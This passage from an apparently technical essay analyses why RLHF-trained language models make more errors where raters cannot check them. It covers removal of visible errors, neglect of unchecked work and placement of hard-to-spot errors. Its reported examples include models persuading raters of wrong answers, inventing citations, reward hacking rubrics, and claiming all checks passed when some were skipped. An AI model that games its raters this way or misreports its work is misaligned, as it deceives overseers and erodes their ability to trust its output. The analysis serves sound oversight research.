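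Training therefore leaves errors where the reward model cannot check, and training with a perfect answer key would leave them in the same places. With the key, the policy would learn that it had guessed wrong about one story, but not what was on the missing pages of the next. When a model lacks the same information as its raters, the errors it cannot avoid are the ones they cannot see. A developer cannot tell from this skew whether approval or correctness shaped the model. To learn anything from skew, the developer needs parts that the model could have got right and that raters could not check.

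Missing text may explain why the policy kept getting questions wrong, but it does not explain why people in the human study, who had the whole passage, were more likely to believe the policy. The policy had apparently learned to write arguments that people accept, which is exploitation in the sense used here.

It learned this, however, when it could hardly become more accurate, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward. Once the full story made accuracy possible, training improved it. This suggests that a policy learns to persuade mainly when it can't improve honestly. If so, difficulty can cause exploitation as well as honest error, which makes the two much harder to tell apart.

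### Confident errors as guesses

Models also state wrong answers confidently, which can look like an attempt to get past a rater. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute this to guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

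Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, before any rater is involved. They compare writing a correct statement with the seemingly easier job of judging whether a given statement is correct. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

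Here |*V*| is the number of acceptable answers to a question, |*E*| is the number of wrong ones, and *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. For a birthday, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model has no information about the person, it misclassifies about half of the statements, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

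The size of the problem depends on how many facts are rare. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes, because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of the share not seen at all. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and a rater could check it in seconds. A birthday found only in a single obituary is likely to be hard both for the model to get right and for a rater to check, so the model's errors are already concentrated where raters check worst before any rater has judged its work.

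Later training can reinforce the habit of guessing. If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", a model that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should always answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published in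 May, makes a similar case.

A model can learn to guess confidently even when the grader makes no mistakes. The answer key marks every wrong guess as wrong, but the model still guesses because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. A model trained to be truthful would therefore also make confident errors on hard questions, so confidence is poor evidence of exploitation. The exception is when the grader can be fooled. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, which may sometimes accept a bluff.

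*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) narrows the argument. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score even for a model that knows nothing. On an open question, guessing helps only if the model has some relevant information, since a random string of text is almost never right.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject explanations based on incentives altogether. They argue that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, continues text in the most coherent way and cannot detect when it lacks facts, so it fills the gaps where its training data are thin. They propose an external checker that compares each claim with a structured body of facts and makes the system decline to answer when a claim fails.

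The claim that incentives cannot affect the cause seems too strong. "I don't know" is text like any other, as they acknowledge, and a reward can make it more or less likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The disagreement matters less for skew than for hallucination in general, because both sides expect errors where training data are thin, and neither side's explanation requires a rater who can be misled.

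Invented citations are harder to explain by the difficulty of the work, because a rater who does not look them up will find them as impressive as real ones. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. Base models invented citations 4.8% of the time. After post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, the rate was 56.7%. Inability alone does not explain so large a jump well, since post-training is unlikely to make a model forget the literature.

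But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be steepest where inventing a source was most tempting, and it was not. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly negative. The post-trained models invented sources much more often when asked for citations, which might show that training had rewarded answers that look well sourced, or only that these models follow instructions. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". The measured rates of invention may also be too high, because the automatic judge sometimes failed to confirm works that exist.

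Naboulsi also cites Ren and colleagues, who studied how often models reach the right answer to a science or mathematics problem by an invalid shortcut, such as trying out candidates one by one. The rate was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on medium ones and 37.4% on hard ones. If this is typical, models cheat more on harder problems, where they also make more honest mistakes, and a developer who finds hidden errors concentrated in hard work should expect some to come from cheating and some from honest mistakes.

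## The view that rating removes visible errors and leaves the rest

Ratings can concentrate errors where raters can't check, even when every part is equally hard to get right and hidden errors never earn higher ratings than correct work. If a manager corrects a trainee's reports but reads only the first half of each, the first halves will improve. The second halves will stay as they were, or get worse if the trainee stops spending time on them. Most of the trainee's mistakes will then be on pages the manager doesn't read, although the trainee hasn't tried to hide anything.

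If the second halves stay the same, this is *removal*, and if they get worse, it is *neglect*. The difficulty explanation doesn't cover either case, because the second halves would have improved if the manager had read everything. In *placement*, mistakes in the second half become more common or harder to find because that pleases the manager.

### Deriving removal from the training objective

RLHF rewards a policy for approval and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that training tries to maximize as

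average reward − (1/*β*) × KL

Here KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and *β* sets how hard training pushes. A larger *β* means a weaker penalty for drifting. For any prompt, the policy that maximizes this quantity gives an output *y* the probability

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *π*₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered a result that control theorists had already found in the 2000s.

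To apply the formula to errors, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if part *i* of an output contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Assume that raters catch the error with probability *v*ᵢ (the part's verifiability), that each caught error costs one point, and that the penalties add up. The average reward for an output is then

*r* = −(*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + …)

so each error multiplies the output's probability by exp(−*βv*ᵢ). Assume also that the starting model's errors are independent, meaning that an error in one part makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The formula then splits into a separate one for each part. Training multiplies the odds of an error in part *i* (the chance of an error divided by the chance of none) by exp(−*βv*ᵢ), or, in logarithms,

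log-odds after training = log-odds before training − *βv*ᵢ

If *β* = 3 and the starting error rate is 20%, the starting odds of an error are 0.25. In a part where raters catch 90% of errors, those odds are multiplied by exp(−2.7), or about 0.067, and the error rate falls to 1.7%.

| Verifiability | Error rate before | Error rate after | Errors in 200 such parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 1.7% | 40 → 3 |
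| 0.5 | 20% | 5.3% | 40 → 11 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 17.7% | 40 → 35 |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 40 → 40 |

Verifiability cannot be negative, so on these assumptions no error rate rises. A model with 200 parts at verifiability 0.9 and 200 at 0.05 would go from 80 errors to about 39, and the hidden share of its errors would rise from 50% to 91%. Its skew of 41 points is larger than the 30 points in the 400-part example, even though the model has become more accurate in every part.

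A perfect answer key would catch every error, so *v* would be 1 for every part and all the error rates would fall to about 1.2%. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that training on preferences and training on correctness have the same objective and differ only in the source of the reward. The removal view therefore predicts skew relative to a model trained on correctness, while the difficulty reading predicts little or none.

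The derivation describes an ideal policy that can set the probability of every output freely. Real algorithms only approximate this, and Shapira and colleagues add that reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and that policies have limited capacity. For skew, the most important gap is that training cannot teach a model to answer new questions about facts it has never seen. As the difficulty reading predicts, a real truth-trained model may therefore keep many of the hard errors that the formula would remove.

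### When hidden errors rise anyway

The prediction that no error rate rises depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, makes a visible error 40% of the time and makes a hidden error 40% of the time, but never makes both at once. With the same *β* and verifiabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, training raises correct answers to 35%, cuts visible errors to 5% and raises hidden errors to 60%. Hidden errors become more common even though correct answers still get the highest reward, because the probability removed from visible errors is divided among the other outputs roughly in proportion to how common they already were.

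This counts as placement, because the hidden errors become more common as raters approve answers that contain them and mark down answers with visible errors. Wen and colleagues' reading task probably resembled this case, because their model could seldom answer correctly from the shortened stories.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule that covers both cases. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(*βr*) among the starting model's outputs. Independent errors that raters sometimes catch are negatively correlated with it, so they become rarer.

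Raters can also object to correct work. If they object to part *i* with probability *f*ᵢ when it is correct, the log-odds of an error there fall by *β*(*v*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) instead. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. At *β* = 3, their ratings would reduce a 20% error rate to about 8%. If raters object to correct work more often than to errors, error rates rise.

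Shapira and colleagues found signs of this when users stated a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The reward favoured these errors even though a rater could have caught them by looking up the facts.

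### How removal makes wrong outputs more convincing

Removing visible errors also weakens the argument from false positive rates. Suppose a long output has ten checkable parts and one hidden error that training does not affect. Raters approve the output only if they find no errors. Before training, each checkable part has a 20% chance of containing an error, and raters catch 90% of those errors, so they approve the output about 13% of the time. After training with *β* = 3, they approve it about 82% of the time.

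The output is wrong both before and after training, so it would count in Wen and colleagues' measure. The false positive rate on such outputs rises about sixfold because training has removed the visible mistakes that used to alert the raters, without adding or disguising any errors.

Some of Wen and colleagues' examples seem to fit this view. After training, their model no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument, and its cinema program gained the missing check on earlier customers but was still wrong. Removing visible errors does not explain the two programs that passed fewer of the full tests after training while raters' opinion of them improved, because removing errors never makes any part worse.

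### Neglect and the economics of unmeasured work

Neglect requires a further assumption, that better work on one part leaves less effort for the others. The standard account is an economics paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the tests. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality or, if the employer can guarantee quality, take worse care of the machines.

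Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating. She made the score itself misleading, which goes beyond neglect, but she had the same incentive as a teacher who merely drops creative writing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract may pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure the rest well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this result to AI. Developers of a self-driving car can easily reward speed but not consideration for other drivers, so they may need to reward speed less than they could.

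Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the idea into a model of a trained policy. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, of which the evaluator scores only some. Each dimension has a true weight *w*, its importance to the developer, and a scored dimension also has a reward weight *r*. The *alignment gap* *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluator's scores drive the policy instead of the developer's real aims. The policy behaves as if each dimension had an *effective weight*:

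scored dimension: *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

unscored dimension: (1 − *λ*)*w*

The *distortion index* *D* is the effective weight divided by the true weight. Every unscored dimension has *D* = 1 − *λ*, the lowest possible value.

Suppose there are two parts, one checked and one unchecked, each with a true weight of 1. The checked part has a reward weight of 1, and *λ* is 0.5. The effective weights and the distortion indices are then both 1 for the checked part and 0.5 for the unchecked part. Suppose also that the quality of each part is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The policy shifts effort until one more unit would add the same value in either part, which happens when effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. The ratio is 1 to 0.25, so out of 100 units of effort, 80 go to the checked part and 20 to the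 unchecked part.

| | Best split | Trained policy's split |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the checked part | 50 | 80 |
| Effort on the unchecked part | 50 | 20 |
| Quality of the checked part | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Quality of the unchecked part | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Total true value | 14.1 | 13.4 |

The example also shows that Wang and Huang misinterpret their index. They state that a scored dimension receives too much effort if *D* is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. Here the checked part has a *D* of exactly 1, yet its effort rises from 50 to 80. With a reward weight of 0.8, its *D* would be 0.9 and its effort would still rise, to 76. Effort depends on how a part's *D* compares with that of the other parts, so a developer who only compared *D* with 1 would draw the wrong conclusion.

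Wang and Huang prove that unscored dimensions never receive more effort than in the best possible split, but not that these dimensions end up worse than before training. If training also made the model more capable, so that its effort budget grew from 100 to 250, the same 80/20 split would give the unchecked part 50 units, as much as an untrained model that split 100 equally. A comparison with the untrained model would then show no neglect, even though a truth-trained model with the same budget would give the unchecked part 125.

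### Do parts of an output compete for effort?

Holmstrom and Milgrom did not assume that measured work always crowds out the rest. In their model, a worker divides time between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and working has a personal cost *C* that depends on the time spent on both. People do some unmeasured work without being paid for it, as most teachers do. Their equations imply that one more hour on the measured task changes the time spent on the unmeasured one by

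−*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

*C*₁₂ is how much an extra hour on the measured task raises the cost of the next hour on the unmeasured task, and *C*₂₂ is how much an extra hour on the unmeasured task raises that same cost. If only total hours matter, the two are equal, and the worker gives up an hour of unmeasured work for every hour added to the measured task. If the tasks don't affect each other, *C*₁₂ is zero and the worker doesn't neglect the unmeasured task. If one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the worker does more unmeasured work. For example, a teacher who finds that grammar drills make essays easier to teach might do more of both.

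Wang and Huang assume a fixed budget, so effort added to one dimension must come from another. They defend this assumption by arguing that any computation is finite, but concede that thinking harder can improve several kinds of quality at once, which would reduce the neglect without ending it.

The parts of a language model's work compete when a resource such as length or context runs short. Wen and colleagues limited programs to 384 tokens, and Greenblatt saw Claude Opus 4.5 finish early as it ran out of context. Without such a limit, a model can write two sections with equal care. Neglect is therefore more plausible in long tasks that strain a model's limits than in short answers. Wang and Huang predict, but have not tested, that the same model will neglect unscored work more when it has more tools, because the number of ways that tools can interact grows faster than developers can build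 checks for them.

### Evidence of neglect in trained models

The closest evidence comes from training with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using another AI model to mark answers against each checklist item. This marker agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of items, so it applied the rubric fairly well. The same panel then compared answers from before and after training.

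The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to what an answer should include, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. The share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

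Removal alone would not make factual correctness fall, so these results favour neglect. But the answers became much longer, which doesn't fit a fixed budget of words. The model seems to have added claims without making sure each was right. Longer answers would contain more wrong claims even at a constant error rate, so the increase in wrong claims that Mahmoud and colleagues report is weaker evidence than the fall in rated correctness. They describe their evidence for the cause as correlational, and they trained only one model per setting and used only AI models as judges.

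*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) found something similar for readability. Total rubric reward kept rising during training while the score for communication style stagnated, because the model padded its answers with irrelevant or redundant items that matched the rubric and ignored requirements to be readable and concise. The padding made the answers harder to check, but it earned reward by matching more rubric items, whether or not it hid any errors.

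There is less evidence about code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 124 studies on improving AI-written code, found that only 15 measured any quality that the method was not designed to improve, so most would have missed a loss in other qualities. None of the security studies it tabulated reported readability or running time. The review describes one such loss, in a training pipeline where repeated security fixes produced overcomplicated, low-quality code and training on that code made the models less useful.

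### Telling the readings apart

The 400-part example began with 40 errors in the 200 parts raters can check and 40 in the 200 parts they cannot. If training leaves 10 checkable errors and 40 uncheckable ones, the removal of visible errors explains the result. It does not explain a result of 10 checkable errors and 70 uncheckable ones, because 30 new errors have appeared where raters cannot check.

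| | Before training | 10 and 40 errors | 10 and 70 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Hidden share | 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Skew | – | 30 points | 37.5 points |
| Errors that raters catch | 40 | 13 | 16 |

(The last row assumes, as before, that raters catch 90% of the errors in checkable parts and 10% in the others.)

Raters would see almost the same improvement in both cases, and the skew differs by only 7.5 points, but training eliminated 30 errors in one case and none overall in the other. A developer who reports only skew would miss this difference, so the number of hidden errors before and after training matters more than their share.

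A developer cannot tell neglect from placement by the count of 70 alone and has to look at the errors themselves. If the policy moved effort away from the uncheckable parts, it could make 30 more errors there without any of them winning approval. Neglect should leave careless work of every kind, including gaps and faults that would look bad to a rater who checked, whereas placement should favour errors that look right. Giving the model more time or space should also reduce neglect, but not necessarily placement.

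Wang and Huang make a similar distinction. In the regime they call Goodhart, a policy shifts effort within a fixed system of evaluation, while in the Campbell regime it produces outputs that are harder to evaluate. They conjecture that a policy switches from the first to the second above some level of capability, because extra effort on the work itself brings diminishing returns. They also note that more capable models write longer and more complicated outputs, which are harder to check even if training doesn't reward that difficulty. A drop in readability on its own is therefore weak evidence of placement.

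| Reading | Visible errors | Hidden errors, compared with before training | Hidden errors, compared with a truth-trained model | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Fall | Stay level or fall more slowly | About the same | About the same as the truth-trained model's |
| Removal | Fall | Stay level or fall slightly | More | Unchanged |
| Neglect | Fall | Rise if effort is limited | More | Falls in right and wrong outputs alike, if raters don't reward it |
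| Placement | Fall | Rise, or stay level but become harder to find | More | Falls mainly where there are errors |

Neglect explains the less readable programs in Wen and colleagues' study better than placement does, because the training reward did not depend on clarity. Wen and colleagues compared the structure of wrong programs only, so it is unclear whether the correct ones also became harder to read. If they did, the case for neglect would be stronger.

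### When neglect misleads

Neglect can mislead raters even when the output contains no false statement. In the 80/20 example, suppose the raters cannot see the unchecked part and assume its quality is still 7.1. They would value the output at 16.0, up 13% from 14.1, although its true value has fallen by 5%. Compared with a policy that splits its effort equally, the trained policy looks better and the raters overestimate it more, so it meets Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation. Removal does not meet the definition if it leaves the hidden parts no worse than before, because the raters' old assumption about them is still correct.

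Many people would hesitate to call this deception, since a worker who does less where nobody looks has not necessarily lied. The case for calling it deception is clearer when the output describes unfinished work as complete. If a model runs eight of ten checks and writes "all ten checks passed", skipping the other two may be neglect, but the sentence is a false claim and should be counted separately.

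The formula for removal shows how training could produce such claims. Suppose a model that leaves a gap in its work admits it 90% of the time and claims to have finished 10% of the time. Raters deduct a point when they notice the gap. They always notice it when the model admits it, but only 5% of the time when the model claims to have finished. At *β* = 3, training raises the share of false claims from 10% to about 66%. The raters never preferred a false claim to finished work, but on average they deducted less for a false claim than for an admitted gap.

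Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a human parallel, a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair. The shop can count repairs but cannot easily measure whether a diagnosis was right, and mechanics respond by misleading customers about what their cars need.

If raters deducted nothing for an admitted gap, the share of false claims in the example would fall slightly, to about 9%. But the model would then lose nothing by leaving work undone, as long as it said so.

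## Can verifiability be measured separately from the model's errors?

The 400-part example assumed that raters could check 200 parts and not the other 200. A developer with real outputs has to find out which parts raters can check. The easiest method is to call a part uncheckable if raters missed the trained model's error in it, but this makes the test circular.

Suppose that every part is equally easy to check and that raters catch half of all errors. A model makes 20 errors, the raters catch 10, and training corrects those 10. If the developer labels the parts with missed errors as uncheckable, the share of errors in parts labelled uncheckable rises from 50% before training to 100% afterwards, even though a new group of raters would catch about half of the remaining errors. Parts without errors also get no label under this method, so nobody can compare error rates between checkable and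 uncheckable parts.

How well raters catch a model's errors also depends on which model made them. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for the same pool of olympiad problems, then check their own and each other's proofs. All three caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest proof writer, most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. A developer who used these results to score how easily problems can be checked would conclude that a problem is easier to check when a weaker model wrote the proof.

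An independent measure of verifiability has to use either errors that the trained model did not make or features of a part that do not involve errors.

### Planting known errors

The most direct method is to plant errors, as *EduPanel* did. An experimenter takes work that experts have confirmed as correct, inserts an error into the part being scored, and mixes the altered work with unaltered work so that raters cannot assume something is wrong. The raters then review it with the same time and tools as the raters in training. The share of planted errors they flag is the part's verifiability, and the share of correct parts they object to is the false alarm rate.

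Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, did something close to this with AI reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, then inserted one error of each of five types into every piece. The reviewers were a fresh session of the same model and three models from other developers. The table gives the share of planted errors that each reviewer found.

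| Type of planted error | Same model, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Inconsistency within the work | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Context not handled | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Missing function | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

Every reviewer found wrong facts and inconsistencies more often than the other three types of error, all of which involve omissions. This fits Greenblatt's reports of skipped work that nobody noticed.

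The exact percentages are less reliable than the order. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number and keywords, and it accepted a correct line number as a match even if the reviewer had described a different problem. Song did not check the matches by hand. The keywords were Korean, so the program may have given too little credit to reviews in English, and 20 of the same-model reviewer's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Nobody had confirmed that the work was otherwise correct, so any real but unplanted defect a reviewer found counted as a false alarm.

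Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own, which is why Pandit and colleagues chose not to insert errors. An experimenter can reduce this problem by copying the reference model's own errors into correct work.

### From detection rates to scores

GPT-5.4's results show how to turn detection rates into verifiability scores. Song planted 30 errors of each type, and GPT-5.4 reviewed most of them three times. Repeated reviews of the same error provide less information than reviews of different errors, so I cautiously treat the sample size for each type as 30. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion in a small sample, then gives these ranges.

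| Type of planted error | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 58% | 40–74% |
| Inconsistency | 53% | 36–69% |
| No recovery | 34% | 20–52% |
| Context not handled | 26% | 14–44% |
| Missing function | 21% | 10–38% |

Thirty errors are enough to show that GPT-5.4 catches wrong facts more often than missing functions, but not to rank the types in between. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points either way would take about 100 planted errors of each type, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 400.

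The test needs a score for each part. This score is the average of the detection rates for the different types of error, weighted by how often each type occurs in that part. Suppose that 70% of the reference model's errors in a tutorial's installation steps are wrong facts and 30% are failures to handle context, while in the deployment advice 20% are wrong facts and 80% are failures to handle context.

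installation: *v* = 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.48 (interval 0.35 to 0.62)

deployment: *v* = 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.32 (interval 0.19 to 0.45)

The intervals overlap, but both scores depend on the same two detection rates. The difference between the scores is 16 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 28, so the installation steps are probably easier to check. These intervals assume that the weights are exact and that the two detection rates are independent. Any uncertainty in the scores carries over into the estimate of skew.

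The weights must come from the reference model. If a developer used the trained model's errors instead, and training had shifted that model toward errors that are hard to catch, the parts containing those errors would get lower scores because of the errors being tested.

The detection rates also leave out false alarms. Only 28.6% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, and the rest could be false alarms or real defects. The scores above are therefore best treated as an illustration of the method.

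### Time, tests and complexity

A cheaper measure is the time people need to reach a correct verdict. The experimenter gives reviewers work whose errors experts have already identified, sets no time limit, and records when each reviewer reaches the correct verdict. A part's verifiability for a rater with *t* minutes is then the share of reviewers who found its error within *t* minutes. The calculation must include reviewers who never find the error, because otherwise the hardest parts would look quick to check. It should exclude parts without errors, because a reviewer who approves everything at a glance gets those right immediately.

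The time experts take to check work suggests how far training raters fall short. Pandit and colleagues' annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade one proof, and reviewing the grades took another 63 minutes. Grading alone took roughly 10 minutes for each of a proof's nine or so steps, while Wen and colleagues' raters had 10 minutes for a whole program.

Developers can estimate how hard code is to check without asking people to review it. *Test coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. If a rater's tests never reach a branch, they cannot reveal a fault there, and the rater would have to find it by reading the code. Cyclomatic complexity, which Wen and colleagues compared, is a rougher guide to how much the tests might miss. Both measures can be calculated whether or not the program contains an error.

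Both can mislead, because a test can run a faulty line and still produce the right output. Software engineers handle this with *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes small changes to the code one at a time, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and reruns the tests after each one. If a rater's three tests catch 3 of 12 altered versions of a function, the function's verifiability by those tests is about 0.25. Mutation testing plants errors automatically, but these small errors may be easier or harder to catch than a misunderstanding of the whole problem.

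### Step labels for proofs

A proof can't be checked by running tests, so someone has to read it. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems and split them into 1,860 steps. They employed 52 annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet and mathematical software, and three rounds of review followed. They judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong.

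These labels identify the errors but not how easily a rater would have found them. Measuring verifiability requires other reviewers to check the same steps without seeing the labels. Pandit and colleagues used 29 AI verifiers for this, a few of which appear below.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 48% |
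| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

The last column is the average verifiability of a wrong step for each verifier, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus the middle column. The weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. For example, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B approved a step that the human annotators rejected, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value.

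In the formula from the previous section, training pushes against an error in proportion to verifiability minus the false alarm rate. That difference is about 0.73 with GPT-5 as the rater and 0.12 with GPT-4.1, so a developer who used GPT-4.1 to rate such proofs would remove few of the errors.

The annotators also marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so one mistake could produce several wrong steps, and a verifier that noticed it could get credit for all of them. GPT-5 recognized 94% of the faulty solutions, but when Pandit and colleagues asked it for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 63%. The 63% figure is more relevant to a test of where errors occur. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

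### People and models as raters

How verifiable a part of an output is depends on who is checking it. A developer who wants to explain what training rewarded needs to measure verifiability for whoever supplied the reward, while finding out whether an output will mislead its readers requires measuring it for people.

People and models can differ a lot in how well they detect errors. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, wrote 150 templates that generate engineering problems with worked solutions. They hid defective templates among these and had three experts in each branch of engineering review them. The experts rejected the defective templates in all 60 readings. In a separate check, Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions that still reached the correct answer. Four AI judges labelled at most about a third of these as errors, and programs that checked numbers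 and arithmetic flagged none. The two sets of errors were different, and the experts worked through an example of each template by hand, so the results do not show how large the gap would be on the same material. Raters with three minutes might not have done much better than the AI judges.

Models do nearly as well as people on other kinds of checking. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 checks of whether a piece of AI work met a stated requirement. It scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met requirements that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet.

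| Judge | Research reports | Records of coding work |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 70.8 |

The research reports averaged about 7,100 tokens and the coding records about 49,400. Most models' performance dropped more than people's did on the longer material. The human figure may be somewhat too high, because Peng and colleagues scored people against final labels that they had built from those same people's answers.

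A judge that catches 75% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of good work has a balanced accuracy of 85%, and so does one that catches 95% and raises false alarms on 25%. A balanced accuracy of 85% therefore can't be treated as a verifiability of 0.85, and a developer who wants to score parts of the work needs the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately.

Two equally skilled raters can also miss different errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 64 of Song's 150 planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. A part that counts as uncheckable for one reviewer may therefore be checkable for two different reviewers together.

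People's verifiability scores also depend on their workload. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators relied more on surface cues as their tasks became denser over three rounds. The evaluation forms also changed between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only cause. Even so, an experimenter who plants errors in a short session with fresh raters will probably overestimate how many errors tired raters catch.

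### Sources that exist, open and support the claim

A citation makes a claim easier to check only if the source exists, the rater can open it, and it supports the claim.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems, including deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. The study classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. It classed 3% to 13% of each system's addresses as invented, and Google's deep-research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of addresses did not open, but only 3.5% seemed to be invented. The other dead addresses had pointed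 to real pages that had since gone offline.

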